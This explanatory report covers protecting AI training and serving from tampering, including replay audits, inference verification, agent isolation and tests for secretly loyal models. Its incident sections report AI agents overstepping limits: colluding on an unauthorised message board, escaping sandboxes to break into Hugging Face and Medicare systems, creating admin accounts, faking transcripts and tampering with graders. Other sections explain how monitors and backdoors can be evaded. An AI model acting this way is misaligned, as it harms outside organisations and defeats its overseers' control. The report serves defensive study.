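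The method is slow. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that it takes about five times as long as well-optimised ordinary training, with hashing excluded from both. With a hash at every step, as in the real run, ordinary training was about 6.7 times faster. Partly because of this slowdown, the team trained their model, OPEN-1B, on a tenth as much data as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and it scored lower on most tests. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept such a slowdown. Determinism on one fixed type of hardware slows training far less and would satisfy an auditor who can use the developer's machines.

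### How much to store and how much to replay

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have companies save a snapshot at every training step, containing some or all of the weights, gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights), settings, seeds and data. They acknowledge that this would probably create major storage problems.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters for 100,000 steps. To resume training from a given point, it needs a saved snapshot, which in a common set-up stores about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that guide the updates. One full snapshot is therefore about 14 terabytes.

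| What the company saves | Number saved | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| A full snapshot of every step | 100,000 | 1.4 exabytes |
| A full snapshot of every thousandth step | 100 | 1.4 petabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of every step | 100,000 | 3.2 megabytes |

A large company can afford to store a petabyte, which is 1,000 terabytes. An exabyte is 1,000 times more. The sensible choice is to save a snapshot of every thousandth step and a hash of every step. An auditor can then load a snapshot, replay the next 1,000 steps and compare the hashes. If someone tampered with that segment, the first hash that differs shows at which step.

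The hashes take up almost no space, but computing them takes time because the software has to read the entire training state. In the OPEN-1B run, this took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

Replaying all 100 segments would take about as much compute as training the model again, so an auditor might replay five chosen at random. If someone tampered with one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of finding it. If someone tampered with ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 42%, because the probability that none of the five was tampered with is (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96), or about 58%. Replaying 20 segments raises the chance to 20% if one was tampered with and about 90% if ten were.

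Random replay works well against someone who interferes throughout the run, but poorly against someone who interferes only once. A single tampered segment affects all the later ones, yet those still replay correctly because they start from the tampered snapshot.

An attacker may need to poison only one segment. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would train on 20 trillion tokens, or 200 million per step. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would fit easily into a single step. But they scattered their documents through the whole run, so it is uncertain whether a backdoor planted all at once would survive the rest of training.

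An auditor is more likely to catch tampering by replaying every segment in the last part of the run, where less training remains to undo a change, and a sample of the earlier segments. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter, so the auditor may be able to replay them completely. The developer should hand over all its hashes before the auditor chooses which segments to replay. Otherwise, a dishonest employee who knows the auditor's choice can tamper with the other segments.

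Replaying the training run won't detect poisoned data that is listed in the signed manifest. If the manifest includes poisoned web pages, the auditor's machine will train on them too and reproduce the recorded weights exactly, so the model will pass the audit. Donaghy and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but it does force a poisoner to leave the poison in the declared data, where investigators may find it later.

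Someone still has to inspect that data. Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for consistency with its constitution for Claude. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. A recent repeat again found nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about widespread problems but provide little evidence against a small attack, since a 1% sample would contain only two or three of 250 poisoned examples.

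### Swapping the model or its instructions

A complete training record doesn't stop someone who controls the serving system from swapping the weights or rewriting the system prompt after release. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious prompt could contain the password for a backdoor already in the weights.

The simplest defence is for each server to hash the weights before loading them and compare the result with the signed release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check periodically while the model is in use. The same signature should cover the system prompt, the safety filters and the rules that decide which customers get which model, because a check on the weights alone would miss changes to them.

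An intruder who fully controls a server can make it report the right hash while it runs something else. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore prefer a check that hardware enforces. Attestation, the chip-signed report described earlier, can provide this if it covers the hashes of the weights and prompt as well as the software. The company's gateway can then refuse to send customers' requests to any server without a valid report. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) treats Intel's and Nvidia's hardware protections as an extra layer against people with privileged access to the machines.

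Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip. It normally describes what the server loaded, so it won't reveal that someone altered an answer after it left the protected chip. Checking the answers themselves would detect such changes.

### Checking answers against the approved weights

Faults in serving a model can go unexplained for weeks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It also reports that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use. These were not attacks, but a small, deliberate change to a model's behaviour could go unnoticed among such faults.

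Inference verification tests for this by running the approved model on a sample of logged requests. The verifier can't require identical text, because rounding affects a model's answers as well as its training. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times with its randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, allows for these small differences:

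1. The server logs the request, the answer and the random seed.
2. The verifier feeds the request and answer into a trusted copy of the approved model. The model scores every possible next token at each position. This takes one pass, so it is several times faster than writing the answer again.
3. The verifier adds the random noise that the seed produces. The token with the highest total is the one the server should have chosen.
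4. It subtracts the total for the server's actual token from the highest total. The result is zero if the server chose the expected token.
5. It averages the results over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest servers produce.

For example, suppose the approved model scores "cat" at 5.0 and "dog" at 4.9, and the noise adds 0.2 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The totals are 5.2 and 5.3, so the output should be "dog". If the server returned "cat", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "fish", with a total of 1.0, the gap is 4.3, and the approved model almost certainly didn't produce that word under those settings.

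Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the server was honest. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. They scored how well it separated honest servers from faulty ones while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest batches, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the server | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
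|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | Above 0.999 within 300 tokens | Above 0.999 with 2 tokens |
| Less precise short-term memory (the KV cache) | Reliable after about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Reliable after about 4 to 20 tokens, depending on the model and hardware |
| Slightly more randomness than declared | Reliable for the smaller models; its basic version failed on the largest when honest servers used mixed hardware | Cannot detect it |

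Activation-DiFR, the more sensitive method, has the server save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it generates text. The verifier runs the approved model on the same text and compares fingerprints. But the fingerprint shows only how the approved model would process that text, not which model wrote it. A dishonest operator could generate the text with any model, run the approved model over it and submit a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues note that this would take as much compute as running the right model. That would deter a company that swaps models to save money, but not a saboteur.

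The main experiments didn't include fine-tuned or backdoored weights, so the error rates don't directly apply to tampering. Checking tokens might still catch a backdoor. If a swapped model produces the harmful code its attacker wants, that code should contain tokens the approved model would not have chosen. If every token matches, the user received the answer the approved model would have given anyway. But it is hard to check the right answers, because the swapped model might misbehave for only one customer.

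*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could set up such checks. The system logs each request and answer with the seed, the software version and the exact model release. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of the requests, and the security team investigates large differences from the logged answers. The design assumes that the checking server is honest, that nobody can edit the log, and that nobody can predict or influence which requests the server selects. Those assumptions are least likely to hold against an executive or administrator who controls both the serving system and the checks, so different people should run the two.

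The log also has to show that the server used the approved system prompt. If an attacker changes the prompt and the verifier treats the changed version in the log as normal input, the approved model will reproduce the bad answer and the check will pass.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the system to stop a thief from hiding pieces of a model's weights in ordinary answers. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the amount of information that could escape unnoticed to less than 0.5%. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false-alarm rate of below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction.

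The false-alarm rate would matter a great deal for detecting tampering. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, 100 of them from a swapped model, and the company checks a random 1%. It has about a 63% chance of checking at least one answer from the swapped model. If the false-alarm rate applied to whole answers, a rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and staff would struggle to find any real one among them. A rate of 0.01% would produce about ten.

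A company can reduce false alarms by running its checks on the same hardware and software as its servers. On matching systems, Token-DiFR reliably detected even the small changes it had missed on mixed hardware. If the software were fully deterministic, the verifier could require an exact match. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for one type of calculation within the model.

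### Checks by customers and outside auditors

Both DiFR methods need a copy of the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that auditors who look only at a model's behaviour or style may miss a realistic substitution. It proposes giving a trusted auditor secret material for checking the reasoning summaries that users see.

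Other proposals have the developer make commitments before anyone asks for proof. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of the reference model, which identifies the model without revealing it. With each answer, the server also sends a commitment to the scores it used to choose the tokens, so any later change to those scores would be detectable. Auditors select answers at random, and the developer has to prove that the scores are consistent with the reference model. The server has to store about 1 kilobyte per token, which it can delete if nobody requests an audit within a set time.

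*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* uses a commitment to the model's internal activity for a similar reason. If an auditor asks for evidence only after the server has answered, a dishonest developer can run the advertised model then and present the result.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

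These methods all show that the developer used the model it committed to. If that model already had a secret loyalty, its answers would still pass these checks.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic is testing inference verification on its own service. *Previous goals*, its archive of safety commitments, includes an April 2026 plan to prototype "provable inference" by 30 September. The company feared that very sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. It wanted to sign outputs to tie them to a specific set of weights.

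On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved this goal. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real requests and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems as tokens. The signing has caught one fault, which Anthropic calls extremely rare and benign. Anthropic now uses the name "inference verification" because several methods could provide the assurance it wants.

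Running on production systems is an advance on laboratory tests with small open models, and the fault suggests that signing can detect rare errors under real conditions. But a signature shows only that nobody changed a token after signing, not which weights produced it. Signing all internal traffic therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has verified all its answers.

Anthropic gives no error rates and doesn't say what share of answers the prototype checks or which method it uses. One harmless fault isn't enough to show how often the system would miss a deliberate swap. Anthropic could measure this by loading slightly altered weights onto a few test servers without telling the team that runs the checks. It could then publish how many of those servers the system caught and how many unaltered servers it wrongly flagged.

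## Restrict and monitor AI agents inside the developer's own systems

Checking which model is running doesn't limit what that model does. An AI agent is a model that not only writes answers but also runs programs, edits files and uses other software, sometimes for hours without supervision. Even an agent that runs from the approved weights can have all the access a saboteur would need.

### Why an agent counts as an insider

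*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the US government's definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access and actions that can do damage. The damage may be accidental, so the definition covers an agent that deletes a dataset by mistake as well as one that sabotages it. The paper covers agents in government agencies, but AI developers give their agents similar access. Most of the official definitions refer to "a person" or to personnel, so a security team that followed them literally could monitor every employee without monitoring any agents.

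An incident in July 2026 showed that the risk from AI models is less like the risk from people than Pistillo and colleagues suggest when they call the two "functionally indistinguishable". OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep separate during a security test worked together to break into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

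Agents are often copies of the same model, so a backdoor planted in that model is present in every copy. A rule that one agent must approve another's changes then gives little protection, because both have the same backdoor. The rule works better for human engineers, since a spy who recruits one of them hasn't recruited the rest. Copies don't always behave identically, though. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents that found the message board refused to take part, and that one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

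Agents also work faster than people and quickly share what they learn. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that hundreds of agents were soon using one agent's method of getting data from Hugging Face.

Background checks on people can draw on years of history, but a new checkpoint has none, and further training can change how it behaves. Pistillo and colleagues instead propose having testers try to provoke misconduct in the conditions where the agent will work, then monitoring it continuously. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers test a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody intended, before using it internally.

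The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many employees, but it is unclear whether any threat deters an AI agent. In July, some agents ended their own runs, risking failure on their tasks, so that other agents could learn how the scoring worked.

The company can, however, monitor an agent more closely than any employer could monitor staff. It can record everything the agent does, read the reasoning it writes out as it works (its chain of thought), pause it, and run it again on the same task.

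### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had left out several safeguards that its public products have. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared internal package service so that the agents could install software. Agents used this service to leave messages for each other, and they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

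Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

OpenAI gives the following sequence of events in its technical report on the incident.

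| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
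| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident and tells the company |

OpenAI noticed that something was wrong about eight days after the break-in began, and took another day to make the connection. But its security tool had detected the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff identified the message board but let the test continue, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was. Better detection would not have fixed this. OpenAI is now writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects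 staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Isolation failed because the sandboxes depended on a shared service that had its own route to the internet. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also limiting outbound connections to a small set of approved destinations.

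OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This evidence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

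OpenAI also found that the software and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. A developer could keep such protections on by default for internal work, and more strictly isolate any test that requires removing them.

No independent reviewer has confirmed that these changes work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and planned fixes. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

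### Medicare and other incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for public data on medicine spending in the Australian state of Victoria. When the Medicare statistics service refused a request, the agent found a vulnerability and got into internal files. The files did not include individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. A list of approved websites would not have stopped the agent, because it had a legitimate reason to visit the site. OpenAI had no effective controls on what the agent did after the refusal.

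OpenAI discovered the access only when it reviewed old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, using documents tabled on 23 November. The agent got in on 19 June, and OpenAI had noted this internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later. Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. Services Australia saw the email the next day.

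OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that the agency might not have discovered it without the email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned to share even partial information. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

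OpenAI was less forthcoming about an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. Fortune reported that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. A check before every test can catch a misconfigured test environment like the one described earlier. A program inside the environment tries to contact an outside address, and the test doesn't start if the connection succeeds.

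METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations.

### When an agent can change its successor

In these incidents, stopping the agents ended the attack. The damage would be much harder to undo if an agent had altered the data, training code or graders for the next model. That model would keep the resulting behaviour even after the company shut down the agent, and might then help train its own successor. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could unknowingly use a scheming AI system to automate its research, giving the system more resources and influence.

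An AI agent might not need much access to plant a backdoor. If agents write 1% of a fine-tuning set of 1 million examples, that is 10,000 examples, or 40 times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues.

An agent could also change a successor by tampering with the grader used to train it. The agents in the July incident tried to trick or tamper with their scoring program, and studied how to hide evidence of cheating. They had misunderstood how OpenAI's version of the program worked, so the attempts did not raise their scores. Successful tampering during a test produces a false result, but during reinforcement learning it could teach the model to cheat.

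OpenAI's training may have accidentally had a similar effect. Agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May, and the more serious kinds of message became more common over one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident. Agents also tried more often to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. If so, a gap in a training sandbox can change how a model behaves even when nobody edits its data or code.

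A company can still use agents for this work if it separates preparing a change from putting it into effect.

| The agent's job | Access it needs | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Write training examples | A queue for proposed examples | The approved training set |
| Improve training code | A copy of the code and a small test run | The code used in the real run |
| Improve a grader | Sample answers with known scores | The live grader, and any grader that scores the agent itself |
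| Investigate a failed run | Read-only logs and checkpoints | Permission to replace a checkpoint or restart the run |

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models to be "very low (though not negligible)", based partly on its monitoring. It also thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Agents would then make many more of these changes, and fewer people would understand each one.

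### Identity, permissions and isolation

An engineer might ask an agent to speed up the program that removes duplicates from training data. The job is routine, but the program affects which data the next model learns from. Most of the protection against a harmful change comes from security measures that companies already use for ordinary software.

Before the agent starts, the company's systems create a separate identity for it, tied to the checkpoint it runs on, the engineer who made the request, and the task. Every change the agent makes carries this identity, so staff can later find everything that one agent or checkpoint produced. OpenAI had instead given many of its research agents the same credential for the package service, and removed it from new work only after the early July outage. When agents share a credential, staff may be able to tell from a log that one of them did something,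 but not which one. They also can't revoke the credential for one agent without cutting off the rest.

The agent then gets a credential that expires after perhaps an hour, and a separate service renews it while the job continues. A one-hour credential stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, while a 30-day credential works for another 15 days. But expiry doesn't help if agents can issue credentials themselves. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The service that issues credentials therefore needs stronger protection than the systems the agents use.

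Under least privilege, this agent can read the program and a sample of documents, and can edit its own copy of the program. It can't open the full training set or the store of passwords. If an agent serves many people, it should handle each request with only the permissions that it and the requester both hold. Otherwise, an intern could ask it to open a file the intern isn't allowed to see. If the agent passes part of the job to other agents, they should get no more permissions than it has. Stix and colleagues also want companies to set access tiers that determine which employees can use the most advanced internal models.

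Each agent works in its own virtual machine, which the company deletes after the job. Agents may be able to communicate through any service that several of them can write to. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI's package service did not keep users' activity separate, so agents could see signs of each other before they began exchanging messages. A company can instead give each virtual machine a read-only copy of the approved packages. This takes more storage, and an agent will sometimes have to wait for a missing package.

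The network blocks every connection except those to a list of approved destinations. For this job, the list might contain only the package copy and the service that receives finished code. Equipment outside the workspace should enforce the list, because an agent that takes control of its own machine could change rules stored there. The company also needs to check what each approved service can connect to, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an approved service.

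Some agents do need the web. For high-risk work, OpenAI now limits them to a service that provides saved copies of web material, and only when a specific task needs it. A saved copy of the public Medicare figures would have given the agent nothing to break into. But saved pages may be out of date, and an agent can't use them to search a live database.

### Records, review and shutdown

Systems outside the workspace should record the agent's actions, because an agent may be able to falsify records made inside it. In July, some agents made their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all were small in scale. According to Greenblatt, agents also changed some action logs, but the investigators did not see them alter the original records behind the transcripts. A company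 can compare an agent's transcript with separate records from the network and the host machine. These records should be append-only, and the agent should have no access to the monitor that reads them.

When the agent finishes the duplicate-removal program, it submits the new version for review but can't install it itself. Because the job was only to make the program faster, the old and new versions should keep exactly the same documents. An automated test can run both on the same sample and list any differences for a person to examine. The sample may miss a change that affects only rare documents, so someone who understands the code should also read it. Another copy of the agent's model can help find mistakes, but its approval shouldn't count toward accepting the change.

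Hash checks are useful here too. In July, one OpenAI agent replaced a trusted software image in an internal store with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run the replacement, but a hash check would have rejected it if one had tried.

Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. A company can let agents run small experiments in isolated workspaces without approval, and reserve human review for changes to live training data, training code and graders. If reviewers can't keep up, these changes have to wait, because approving them automatically would remove the protection of human review when agents are making the most changes.

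Staff also need a quick way to stop one agent, every agent on a task, or every copy of a model. A single command should cancel their credentials, freeze their workspaces as evidence, and hold back work they have submitted but nobody has approved. OpenAI is now developing tools to stop tests by type of work, agent or task. In July, its shutdown took ten days:

1. Staff began stopping the tests soon after the alert on 19 July.
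2. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family.
3. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the main model and with models derived from it.
4. On 29 July, staff found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut it down.

A complete list of checkpoints and their descendants would make this faster. Staff also have to remove anything the agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had stored, and used it to regain administrator access.

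Even the new 30-minute limit gives agents time to take many actions. If each of the 700 agents that joined the attack took 60 actions an hour, together they would take 21,000 in half an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. For agents that can affect training, it would be safer to pause the work first and investigate afterwards, and a few hours' delay usually costs less than retraining a model.

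### Anthropic's plan for central records

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to analyse them. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. The analysis would look for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, including attempts to manipulate training. Anthropic kept the goal and the date when it updated its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026.

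Central records could help staff connect events that look harmless separately. For example, an agent might edit a grader, the next model's scores might rise on one kind of task, and an employee from another team might approve the release. Three teams might each see one of these events and ignore it. OpenAI had a similar problem between May and July, when different staff saw different signs of what its agents were doing.

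Records also let a company search for misconduct that it missed at the time, as OpenAI did with Medicare. But these searches are expensive. OpenAI has used about 7,000 specialised chips to review around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

Analysing records as they arrive creates a different problem, which is the number of false alerts. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once and each takes 60 actions an hour, or 1.8 million in total. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 1,800 false alerts an hour. If two of that hour's actions are harmful and the monitor catches both, staff have to find them among about 1,800 alerts.

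The table compares ways of deciding which alerts go to people, assuming that each alert takes five minutes to check.

| Alerts that people check | False alerts an hour | Staff needed at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged action | 1,800 | 150 |
| Agents with at least two flagged actions in an hour | About 50 | 4 or 5 |
| Flagged actions that affect training systems or credentials, if these make up 1% of all actions | 18 | 1 or 2 |

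A company would need more than 600 employees working 40-hour weeks to keep 150 people on duty around the clock. Waiting for a second flag greatly reduces the work, but it misses an agent that can do its harm in one action. It also assumes that false alerts are unrelated, when an agent doing unusual but legitimate work might trigger dozens.

Concentrating on training systems and credentials suits the threat of tampering better, although it would have missed the Medicare access. A second AI monitor could check the remaining flags and pass on the few that still look serious, but it would make mistakes too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They estimate they used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

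OpenAI's 30-minute rule is practical only for a small number of severe alerts. If a company applied it to all 1,800 alerts an hour, staff would have to clear 900 every half hour or pause legitimate work.

### If someone compromises the monitor

An attacker who controls the monitor can hide tampering from everyone who relies on it. An administrator could raise the alert threshold or exclude one project from monitoring. A more capable attacker could plant a backdoor in the monitor's model so that it misses any action containing a certain phrase. Someone could also put text in an agent's files that causes the monitor to classify the work as safe.

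The monitor's weights, instructions and thresholds need the same signatures and approval rules as a model for release, and the people who administer them shouldn't also run the agents. The monitor should be able to raise an alert or pause an agent, but not edit records or grant access. With these limits, a compromised monitor could miss an attack or interrupt work, but it couldn't change the training data.

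A second monitor helps only if it has different weaknesses. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both run on models with the same backdoor, both miss every harmful action that contains the trigger. Using models from different developers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since Draganov and colleagues found that a hidden preference could pass between unrelated model families.

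Staff can plant canaries, here meaning harmless imitations of forbidden actions, to check that the monitor still works. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300 randomly chosen canaries, its miss rate for that kind of action is probably below 1%. But a monitor with a backdoor could catch every canary and still miss forbidden actions that contain the attacker's trigger.

Random human checks don't rely on the monitor, but they cover very little. Someone who reads 100 of the 1.8 million actions taken each hour has a one in 18,000 chance of seeing any particular one. Fixed rules are more dependable for the most important actions. For example, the storage system can refuse any change to the live training set without a person's signature, whatever the monitor reports. An attacker who fooled the monitor would still have to deceive the reviewer or compromise the storage system.

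An executive with authority over the monitor could suppress alerts without any technical attack. Central records would also let that executive see in detail what every employee is doing, including anyone preparing to report a concern. The company could copy a board committee or an outside reviewer on severe alerts and on every change to the monitor's settings. It could also log each search of the records and require two people to approve a search for a named employee.

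## Test the finished model for hidden loyalties

If poisoned data gets past the filters, the reviewers and the people who sign the release, the developer can still examine the model itself. By then the records look normal, the approved weights are running, and the monitors detect nothing because the situation that triggers the misbehaviour hasn't come up yet. Banerjee and Aarne list examining the model as one of four complementary approaches to integrity, along with infrastructure security, data auditing and real-time control of the model in use.

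Testing also covers loyalties that arise by accident, which access controls can't prevent because nobody has broken in or altered anything. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes how this could happen. A model that knows who made it might settle on serving its creators, or it might learn in training that pleasing the chief executive tends to earn reward.

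Auditors can question the model from outside (black-box testing) or examine its internal workings (white-box testing). They can also check the training data if they have it. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (February 2026), Kwon judged that most frontier companies were closer to having to rely only on tests of the finished model.

An attacker can prepare for those tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. If the developer's tests never include that name, the testers see nothing unusual.

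### Models loyal to one politician

The most direct evidence on black-box testing comes from the May 2026 study by Lamerton and Roger. They built model organisms, models with a deliberate flaw, and then tried to find the flaw as an auditor would. They started from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each on 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds:

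- A user with extreme views wants to do something that would help the chosen politician, and the model encourages it.
- A similar conversation concerns the same politician but lacks the extreme intent, and the model refuses.
- A user with extreme views wants to help a different politician, and the model refuses.

The training also penalised the models for drifting from their original behaviour in ordinary chats. The researchers then tested them on new conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the 200 conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent and at most 1% of those about another politician.

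When Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without the two kinds of refusal, its loyal behaviour spread beyond the intended cases. It encouraged extreme users in 39% of conversations where they wanted to act against the politician, and in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled him. The second figure is probably nearer 13%, because the AI judge that scored the conversations tended to flag loyalty where there was none.

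### Questioning the model from outside

The auditors used five fixed methods. They asked the model directly about its loyalty. They wrote the first words of its answer, or of its private notepad, and let it finish. They removed the chat format so that the model continued a text, and they let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each of five levels of prior knowledge.

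Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with the model being tested. They ran 20 of these audits for each model at each level.

| What the auditor knew | Best result for any fixed method | Automated audits with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | About the same as for untampered models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | About the same |
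| The condition that sets off this loyalty | 0% | About the same |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% | Little clear difference |
| Both | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

The fixed methods produced 3,150 answers at the first three levels across seven tampered models, including three described below, and none was a real detection. Knowing the condition didn't help, probably because the auditor still had to guess the right politician and the models refused to help the wrong ones.

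The 17% figure understates how well auditing worked at the fourth level, because it is a share of answers and an auditor needs to catch a model only once. Given the politician's name, the five methods together caught each of the three main models between five and nine times across 150 answers.

A real auditor might not have recognised them, though. Lamerton and Roger checked each answer against a full description of the loyalty they had installed, which an auditor who knows only the politician's name would not have. Models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden objectives to satisfy the questioner, and even an AI judge with the full description was wrong about 35 of the 106 answers it flagged.

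The bottom row of the table has a similar problem. The smallest Qwen model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri audits before anyone had tampered with it and 40% after. Extreme prompts can draw bad answers from a weak model whether or not it is loyal to anyone. Auditors therefore need controls, such as repeating the same conversations about other people. When the researchers gave Petri all the details and compared results for four other politicians, the politician the model was loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

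Questioning a model directly may work better when a hidden trait is always active. Kwon points out that this partly succeeded against the hidden preferences in the Phantom Transfer experiments, where data filters had failed. Questioning worked less well when Draganov and colleagues put the preference behind a backdoor.

### How far the result extends

The loyalty in this study is narrow, so the results are weak evidence about broader loyalties. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a frontier model has. Models of all three sizes learned the loyalty equally well, so the study gives no sign that larger models resist it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster.

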